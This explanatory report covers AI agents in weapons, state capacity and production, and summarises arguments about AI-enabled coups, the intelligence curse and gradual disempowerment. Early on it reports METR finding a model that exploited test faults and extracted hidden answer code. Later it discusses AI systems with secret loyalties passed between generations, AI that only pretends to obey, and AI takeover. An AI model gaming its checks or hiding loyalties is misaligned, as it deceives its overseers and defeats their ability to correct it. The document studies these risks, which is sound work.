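# AI Agents in Weapons and Production: Who Gains Power and Who Could Be Shut Out

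## What AI agents, computing power and state capacity mean here

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software or machines. The best-known agents write computer code. Armed forces have begun to use them too. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that his department was building a network of AI agents to get information to commanders faster, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Software that works the same way steers drones and runs parts of factories.

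Governments and firms have always needed large numbers of people to fight, administer and produce goods, which lets those people bargain, strike or refuse. If AI agents did most of this work, armed force and output might depend less on soldiers, officials and workers, and more on whoever owns the chips and machines. Researchers, officials and critics disagree about whether that will happen, how fast, and who would gain.

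### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is the trained AI, which takes in text, images or sensor readings and produces a response. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the scaffold as giving the model tools and managing the exchange between the model and those tools.

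An agent's model and scaffold run a loop of observing, deciding, acting and checking. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program. The scaffold passes the error message and the relevant file to the model, the model writes a correction, and the scaffold applies it and runs the tests. The test results go back to the model as its next observation. The loop repeats until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or computation.

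An agent can also work through physical equipment instead of files and tests. In a drone, the observation is a camera frame, the decision is which way to turn, the action is a change in motor speed, and the next frame shows whether the drone has moved closer to its target. In a machine tool, a probe measures the part, software works out the next cut, the cutter moves, and the probe measures again. These systems differ from a coding agent in how much time they have and how serious a mistake is. A coding agent can spend a minute on one step. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in a second, so a small, fast program has to steer it, while a larger, slower model might choose the destination or divide targets among a group of drones.

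Much depends on how an agent's work is checked, because an agent can pass the check without doing the job. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of the model's ability ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such runs. A ministry or an army will seldom have checks as exact as a programmer's.

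METR calls those hours a time horizon, meaning how long a task would take a human expert if an agent can complete it with a given reliability, usually half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure for METR in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, the time horizon is now about one human working week and doubles every 3.6 months. This second-hand figure mainly describes software tasks whose success a program can verify. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

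Records from inside AI companies show more modest results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter threshold of 80% success and finds that agents meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap between these times and METR's figure of a week comes from the stricter threshold, and part comes from METR's timing of people who are new to the task and therefore slow. The rest probably reflects the work itself. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that office tasks depend on one another, goals shift along the way, and people may disagree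 about whether someone did the job well. Much of what officials do has the same features.

An AI agent that is skilled at computer work is not necessarily skilled at physical work. Developers produce much of an agent's coding ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well where a computer can check the answer and start the next attempt at once. A coding model's failed attempts use only computing power, but a robot that drops a casting may break it, and someone has to reset the bench before the next attempt. Simulators help, but worn tools, glare and dust are hard to simulate, and there is no collection of touch and force recordings comparable to the text and code on the internet. Forethought, a research organisation, takes the prospect of full automation very seriously, but its report *AI-Enabled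 Coups* (2025) says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Flying is easier than handling objects, because open air holds few obstacles and a small drone has few moving parts. Agents may therefore become useful in weapons well before they can do general factory work.

### Training a model, running it, and where the chips are

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. In training, developers feed a model text, images and practice tasks, and an algorithm gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, to reduce its errors. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips weeks or months and produces a file containing the parameters. To run the model, an operator loads the file onto chips and computes an output for each new input. Each output takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training,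 but an agent needs a new output at every step of its work.

The cost of training limits who can make a leading model, and the supply of chips for running it limits how much work its copies can do. Forethought calculates that a leading AI project could run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI matches top human experts and needs no more computation than a human brain does for the same thinking. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times a person's yearly hours, which gives the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The multiplication is sound, but the estimate depends on those assumptions, and Forethought describes the abilities it assumes as far beyond those of present systems.

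An agent's model can run in a data centre or on a chip inside the drone or robot, which is called onboard computing. A data centre can run the largest models, but the drone or robot then needs a radio link, which adds delay and which an enemy can jam. An onboard chip has to be light and battery-powered, so it runs a smaller model, but it keeps working when the link fails.

Where an agent runs also affects who can switch it off. An owner of compute, meaning a company, state or person that decides how a large stock of AI chips is used, can cut off a customer whose agents run in its data centres. It can't do the same to a model already installed on drones, unless someone built in a lock. It has even less control over an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. People who discuss control over compute often have data centres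 in mind, so their arguments apply only partly to a weapon that runs its model on board.

### The person's place in a weapon

An autonomous weapon, as the term is used here, is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Usage varies a good deal: Tan, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), complains that nobody can agree on what the words mean. It helps to ask what the person does. There are three degrees of involvement:

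- Approval: the weapon waits until a person approves each attack.
- Supervision: the weapon attacks on its own, while a person watches and can stop it.
- Absence: after launch, no person takes part.

A supervised weapon is autonomous by the definition above, since it will fire if the supervisor does nothing. A drone with terminal guidance is not, because a person has chosen the target and software only steers the last part of the flight.

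US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, follows nearly the same scale. According to Bloomberg's report in NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions" and forecasts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the doctrine's forecasts can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the forecasts concern the future.

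The current US directive, issued in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), which quotes the Congressional Research Service. The phrase does not specify how much human involvement is required, so a commander who uses judgement only once, at launch, could claim to comply. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive.

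A system's official degree of autonomy does not guarantee human control, which means a person's practical ability to understand, approve and stop a use of force. An officer who must approve sixty strikes an hour has a minute for each, and might understand very little of what he is formally approving.

### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, and enforce its decisions, by force if necessary. People do most of this work. Tax officials find out who earns and owns what, send bills, audit people who under-report, and seize property from those who refuse to pay. Administrators keep land and company registers, issue permits, pay pensions, and turn a minister's decisions into instructions that local offices can follow. Police and soldiers back these officials with force when people resist, and guard borders and public buildings. These functions depend on one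 another because taxes fund the soldiers, and the threat of force makes people pay their taxes.

A government that works through people has to pay them and keep them willing to follow orders, since a tax official can deliberately lose a file and a conscript can refuse to shoot. Forethought argues that even dictators rely on others in this way, and that this reliance spreads power through society. AI agents could make a state's work cheaper and also remove the people who might refuse to do it. The same technology could therefore improve public services but also allow an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many human supporters.

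Developers can train AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought expects public pressure on them to do so, especially for military and government systems. The power to refuse would then shift from thousands of officials and soldiers to the few people who write and test the agents' rules.

### The argument in five links

The dispute concerns a chain of five claims:

1. AI agents can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers.
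2. Chips and machines then limit how much of this work anyone can do, where the number of willing people used to.
3. Few people own the chips and machines.
4. The owners therefore need other people less, whether to fight, to administer or to produce.
5. The people they no longer need lose income and political weight.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, but could be false even if they are true. Agents might replace tax auditors but not infantry, or infantry but not plumbers, so the claims could all be true of the state but not of the economy, or the reverse.

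The claim about chips and machines depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows faster and faster once automated factories build more automated factories. But in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, and self-replicating machines come later. The owners of AI would still need a great many workers during that first phase.

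The people who own data centres are mostly not the people who own drones, factories and mines. Cheap weapons may also spread power, because many groups can afford them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth credited "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" with the spread of low-cost precision strike when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is a term US federal agencies have used for AI since autumn 2026; it does not mean AI that surpasses humans.)

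Owning computing power also does not guarantee command over how it is used, and an owner may still depend on the state whose soldiers it could supposedly replace. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sought contractual assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. The Associated Press reports that Hegseth insisted on every use the Pentagon deemed lawful, Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

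The last claim depends on what people have besides their work. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work rather than for owning things. If it fell steeply, people with savings, pensions or a vote that still counted might keep a decent living. People with none of these would face economic exclusion, meaning they could no longer earn a living by working and would own too little to live on.

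Four groups disagree about the five claims in this chain. Those who think the owners of AI will stop needing other people accept all five. The second group want their state to automate its forces and factories before its rivals do. They accept that agents can do the work and that chips and machines will limit how much they do, but they care most about which country owns the most, so they deny that a few owners at home are the main danger. Those who expect AI to spread widely and change the physical world slowly deny that agents will soon be able to do most of the work, and that the technology will stay with a few owners. Those who hold that people must keep the decision to use lethal force accept that agents may become able to fight. They deny that commanders must therefore need soldiers less, since law can require a person's judgement in every attack.

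## The view that owners of AI will stop needing other people

People who hold this view accept all five claims in the chain. They think rulers and employers look after ordinary people mainly because they need them, and would have little reason to continue if AI agents and robots did the work.

Three works from early 2025 develop this idea in different ways. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that someone could deliberately use AI to seize power. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, argues that governments and firms will neglect people who no longer bring in money. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their societies without anyone taking it from them.

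### Seizing power without supporters

Even dictators rely on other people, so those who seize a country can lose it when people stop cooperating. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He thinks a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could avoid this problem by using it to replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

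Forethought's argument is about AI that would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and persuasion, and control robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 its three authors wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Their argument does not depend on one company dominating AI or on the country already being a dictatorship.

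The paper lists three developments that would make a coup easier. The first is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. For example, tension with a rival power might lead an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The president, as commander-in-chief, might insist that they obey him, and the developers might train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. In some circumstances the robots would then carry out an illegal order. The president may not have been planning a coup when he asked for their obedience, since leaders have everyday reasons to want staff who follow instructions.

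Developers would find it hard to write a rule that prevents this. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and a weapon that refuses orders too readily is of little use in a war. Davidson told AXRP that a president could defend simple obedience as normal practice, because no one has expected drones to check whether their orders are lawful. He thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids one.

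An AI system might also appear to serve an army while secretly working for someone else, most likely a senior executive at the company that built it. Once AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, each generation could pass this hidden loyalty to the next, and few employees would be in a position to notice. Forethought acknowledges that this would be very difficult today, because developers can only train models to deceive in basic ways that are easy to discover. Detection will also improve, but Forethought worries that outside inspectors might still fall behind if a company's own AI is much stronger than the AI they use to examine it.

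The third development is exclusive access to the most capable systems. If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to stop him. The paper predicts that the number of leading developers will shrink as costs rise, and it cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the leading projects to keep their work from rival states. Access could also narrow within a company. A developer might withhold dangerous abilities from the public and most of its staff, while its chief executive or the head of state demanded full use of them. If AI replaced the company's researchers, fewer people would know what the newest models could do.

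Forethought distinguishes coups that use military AI from more conventional seizures of power. In an army that already relies on autonomous weapons, a leader could order them to carry out a coup. Someone who secretly controlled the weapons could do the same, and a group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some and take over the rest. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that controlling 10% of the army might be enough, if the other 90% consisted of machines that did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

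A company could also build its own force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces all its employees, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones, which he uses against the country's leaders. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to take over its own country. He says in the AXRP interview that this is because manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would not need to conspire with others. Still, he calls corporate coups more speculative than the other ideas because there are so few historical precedents.

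An elected leader could take a slower route and dismantle the checks on his office one at a time. Governments hold many legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences and watch far more of the population. He could also replace the staff of bodies meant to restrain him, such as electoral commissions. A monopoly on the best political advice and propaganda would help him keep winning elections.

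Davidson thinks some of these advantages matter more than others. He told AXRP that loyal AI in the armed forces could be enough for a head of state to carry out a coup, with no need for brilliant strategy once the robots obeyed him. He was much less sure that exclusive access to powerful AI would be enough. Its most obvious use would be to install loyal systems, and without them the case for a successful coup would rest on what Davidson called "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether governments hand large numbers of weapons to systems that one person can command.

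If a coup succeeded, the new ruler could then replace the allies who had helped him. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the state's work. Forethought concludes that such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely.

### Governments and firms that no longer gain from people's work

Drago and Laine describe how people could lose their place in society without anyone plotting it, starting in the offices of large companies. They imagine a manager in 2030 who can buy an AI system that does any junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better, for $10,000 a year. Most firms would first stop hiring junior employees, then lay people off when a recession or a bad quarter gave them a reason. Each new generation of AI would replace employees at a higher level of the company. Any firm that kept its employees would have to compete with others whose costs were far lower.

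Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could slow this down. They also expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work, and think senior staff whose jobs depend on prestige or personal contact would keep them longer than junior staff. The Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast episode, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, adds another barrier, tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn on the job and cannot easily write down.

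The spread of AI would also change what money can buy. Today a rich investor still has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often care more about their work than their salary. If AI matched the best human researchers, anyone who could afford the chips could run copies of such an AI. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while people without it would lose their main way of gaining influence. Drago and Laine expect people who are already rich when this happens to keep their advantage permanently. Without a change of course, the best outcome they foresee resembles a much richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can move up.

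Norway is a telling choice because Drago and Laine mainly compare AI's effects to those of oil in states that live on it. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or help them prosper, since it does not depend on taxing their work. Drago and Laine think AI will be similar because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states will control it, and it will bring in revenue without a large workforce. They call the result the intelligence curse, in which powerful organisations "lose their incentives to invest in people". Schools, wages and welfare would suffer, since each is partly an investment in future workers.

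According to Drago and Laine, however, the powerful have two reasons to care about ordinary people. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can affect who stays in power, for example by voting. AI could remove the financial reason, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes might still need their votes, and voters without jobs would have good reason to demand a share of the wealth. For the curse to take full effect, people's political power would have to weaken as well.

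Drago and Laine doubt that voters would get enough. They expect governments to court the owners of capital, and argue that large reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse or plague rather than deliberate policy. They also cite economic modelling suggesting that growth fast enough to fund a basic income for everyone will come only with general-purpose robots, possibly well after office workers have lost their jobs. If so, the hardest period would be between those job losses and the arrival of the robots.

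Drago and Laine are less certain than Forethought that AI would make coups easier. An automated army needs fewer people to go along with an order, which helps a plotter, but software permissions can control machines more tightly than social norms control soldiers. They do not know which effect would be stronger. They also do not think the curse is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and to give ordinary users control over it.

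### Losing influence with no one to blame

Kulveit and colleagues take a wider view of what people stand to lose. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people taking part. An economy or a state that failed its people badly enough would stop working. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human labour and thought.

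People are both the main producers and the main customers in the economy. Household spending accounts for about 70% of US output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. If AI did the work, much of the money now paid as wages would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think several pressures encourage employers to replace people with AI. For example, employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for a person but face few such costs for an AI system. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people and a stronger reason to automate.

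The result might look like prosperity for a long time. In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer through investments or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford necessities because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making goods that only people need. Entertainment might still be cheap and plentiful, because AI thinking would cost little even where food and housing cost a lot.

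Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. Citizens would struggle to challenge legislation too complex for a person to follow. The state would collect more of its revenue from AI companies, and its automated police would not refuse an order to clear a square of protesters. States would adopt these systems partly because their rivals were doing so. Kulveit and colleagues expect some early effects to be welcome, such as less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

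The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and this limits the damage from a harmful ideology, since a community it ruins can no longer pass it on. AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation even then. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The episode shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another, but people did much of the spreading, and no one has shown that a destructive ideology could survive without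 them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on voters to protect them from the state, moves the problem somewhere else. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would no longer go hungry, but they would depend on the government for everything while it depended on them for very little. Companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to lobby for lighter rules, which would make them wealthier still.

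### Where the three accounts conflict

The intelligence curse requires only that governments and firms follow their own financial interests, whereas a coup requires someone to decide to take power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, even a minister who asks an AI system to draft a bill, or a lonely person who prefers an AI companion, plays a small part in the loss of human control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of the ways AI could cause disaster, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Dividing command of an army among several people might stop someone plotting a coup, but it would not stop thousands of firms from each replacing their staff to keep up with competitors.

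The accounts also differ on timing. Someone who controlled enough soldiers or robots could carry out a coup in days, though an elected leader might spend years removing the checks on his power. Drago and Laine describe job losses that spread with each generation of AI, followed by a loss of power that could be gradual or sudden. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require any sudden advance in AI. Each step looks reasonable, and by the time people want to reverse course, they no longer have the means.

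Researchers also disagree about whether the owners of AI would keep their power. Drago and Laine expect those who hold capital at the crucial moment to keep their position permanently. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to the AI systems, because the economy would become too fast and complicated for owners to supervise. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If that comparison holds, the owners of AI might stop needing other people and then lose control as well. Forethought also thinks a ruler could seize power with AI that only pretended to obey him, and later lose that power to the AI.

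The proposed remedies also conflict. Forethought, like Drago and Laine, wants more people to have access to advanced AI so that no small group can dominate. Wider access would do less to solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and might worsen it, because every firm and ministry with access would face the same pressure to hand decisions over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting what AI may own or decide, but expect these limits to be stopgaps unless most countries adopt them.

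### How likely the authors think it is

The few numbers in these works come from other people. Forethought's main text calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" without giving a probability. Davidson told AXRP that he would rank it as the second most important danger of advanced AI, behind a takeover by AI itself. He thought extra work on coups might do more good than extra work on AI takeover because so few people were studying coups.

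Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that by 2045 wages will have fallen below what a person needs to live on, and a 2 in 3 chance that this will have happened by 2125. His estimate covers only wages, so the chance of economic exclusion should be lower. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Both men present their figures as personal judgements. Because the figures differ so much from what most people expect, the steps of the argument should be examined separately.

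These writers acknowledge some of the weak points in their arguments. Forethought does not know how large an advantage AI will have over people in political strategy. Davidson told AXRP that he expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because developers have no quick way to check whether a political plan would have worked. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that researchers have few points of comparison for measuring how well a society serves people.

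That last problem makes their theory hard to test. Rising incomes and good public services would normally be evidence that a society was working for its members, but both also appear in the milder version of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including workers' share of income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These would help, but laws can grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a fall in workers' share of income would not by itself show that people had lost political influence.

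*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique published in August, questions the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. It finds this assumption, stated or implied, in accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and his co-authors. The objection is strong if progress stalls before AI can replace most workers and officials, because states and firms would still need people. It is weaker if progress stalls afterwards, because a government that had already automated its police would not need better AI to ignore its citizens.

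The view depends on two factual claims. The first is that rulers can stop depending on other people. Machines would have to take over the fighting and administration, and also the repairs, supply and supervision that keep the machines working, because people who did any of those jobs could still refuse. The second is that human labour can lose its value. AI and robots would have to do nearly everything that people are willing to pay for, at a cost below what a person needs to live on.

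## The view that a state must automate its forces and factories before its rivals do

People who hold this view think a government should not delay or forgo automating its army for fear of an AI-enabled coup, because other governments will not wait. A country that keeps relying on soldiers and workers while a rival replaces its own with machines could lose a war, or fall so far behind that the rival gets its way without fighting. Its citizens would then be at the mercy of a foreign government that had never depended on them. Pete Hegseth gave the official American version of this argument in a speech at SpaceX's site in Texas, where he said the United States "must win the strategic competition for 21st century technological supremacy", according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*. His list of the technologies at stake included AI and autonomous systems.

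### Deterrence with cheap weapons

A government deters an attack by convincing rivals that attacking would fail or bring unacceptable losses. The United States has long done this with some of the world's most expensive weapons, which cheap drones can wear down. If a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that stops it costs $1 million, the defender spends twenty times as much as the attacker on each exchange and will probably run out of missiles first. A warship lost in the first week of a war also takes years to replace.

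Reuters' report in The Straits Times describes a growing realisation in the Pentagon that it cannot keep relying on costly weapons. Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and massed drones. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), he compared the sophisticated weapons to lightning and the drones to the wind and rain of a thunderstorm.

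A large stockpile would not deter an enemy for long, because the enemy can learn to jam or shoot down any one design. Hegseth said that Ukraine showed the need for a system that can adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars, as Vincent reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). On this reasoning, engineers and factories deter an enemy as much as the weapons already in storage. A country that could redesign its drones in a week and build a million a month would deter enemies even if its warehouses were empty. The argument for automating the army therefore also supports automating industry.

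### Saving soldiers and making up for a smaller population

Ukraine has about a quarter of Russia's population, so it cannot sustain losing as many soldiers as Russia does. It was also short of tanks and aircraft, so it turned to cheap drones for scouting and attack. Reuters cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, and notes that striking from a distance puts fewer pilots and aircrews at risk. Taiwan and South Korea, where the number of young people is falling, have a similar reason to want machines in the most dangerous places.

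The casualty estimate shows that drones kill many soldiers, but it is much weaker evidence that they reduce the number of soldiers an army needs. A remotely piloted drone still needs a pilot, and other people have to carry, launch and repair it. A small country would gain far more if one operator could direct dozens of machines, which AI agents may make possible. When an interviewer asked Hegseth whether he would equip soldiers with AI or replace them with autonomous systems, he answered, "I think it's going to be both", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*.

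### How one country might outproduce all the others

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leading country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative. He and Will MacAskill returned to the argument in January 2026 on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*.

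He starts with how economies grow today. Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's now and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Davidson means AI that can take over both mental and physical work, could change this by setting off an industrial explosion. The larger a country's economy became, the more robots it could build and the faster it would grow. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If country A starts with twice the output of country B, then by the time A has doubled its output, B has grown by only a third, and A produces three times as much as B. When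 A produces five times its starting output, B has grown by two-thirds, and A produces six times as much as B.

The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. He writes that economies would have to double every couple of years for the leader to end up with nearly everything. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year.

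Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times a quarter would be 200%, so the calculation works only if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

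But no country can make everything it needs. Chip factories depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce chips on its own. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. The leading country would still have more than half of world output, and might accept the loss if its economy would soon be doubling every year. It could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them in order to demand better terms.

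Davidson finds another objection more convincing, which is that countries that are behind can copy the leader. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training methods. Copying might be even easier after AGI. American companies would have plenty of AI labour but would need other countries' factories, workers and raw materials to make the most of it. Their AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales.

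He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to leak less once AI replaces the researchers who know them, because foreign spies would have no human staff to recruit. The commenter makes the strong assumption that other countries neither attack the leader nor impose a severe embargo on it.

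On their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in building physical industry. Such a state could lose the race to AGI and still come to dominate industry. This is plausible, since a government that does not answer to voters can seize land for factories, ignore objections to power stations and hold down consumption to pay for investment. It may also find the early phase easier, when AI still directs human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that these workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI can monitor and advise them. A police state could impose this more easily than a country with strong unions. China also has the world's largest manufacturing sector, which would give AI many factories and workers to direct. But authoritarian governments often waste money on projects that nobody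 dares to criticise, and the United States built an enormous war industry in the 1940s without giving up elections.

Higher output could bring military power. One claim from the conversation, as Forethought summarises it, is that having twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure probably reflects past growth, since an economy that doubles every 30 years is 30 years behind one twice its size. But a larger economy is not always more advanced. India's economy is much larger than that of the Netherlands, yet India has no equivalent of ASML.

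### What governments are doing

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed forces. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have powers similar to those of a military service. The command does not exist yet. Vincent reports that the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress and is aiming for 1 October 2027. Until then, a preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, will bring soldiers, engineers and private companies together to develop weapons quickly, and will move decisions and money closer to front-line units. The Pentagon had already put its drone programmes under a single office three months before the announcement.

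Hegseth also commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future warfare due on 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its leaders are Elon Musk, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Musk and Luckey run companies that could profit from what the study recommends.

The Pentagon later announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, after an investment of $782 million. According to Yeni Safak's *Pentagon delivers 'massive surge' of drones to US Middle East forces*, the delivery included over 24,000 counter-drone systems, over 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned vessels. About 95% of the systems were therefore for defence against drones. The delivery shows that the Pentagon can buy cheap equipment in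 quantity, but not that it has an automated army, especially as a person may steer an attack drone all the way to its target.

By late November the Pentagon had also adopted the government's new term for AI and renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that President Trump and his staff suggested the new term would commit the government to developing AI faster than its adversaries.

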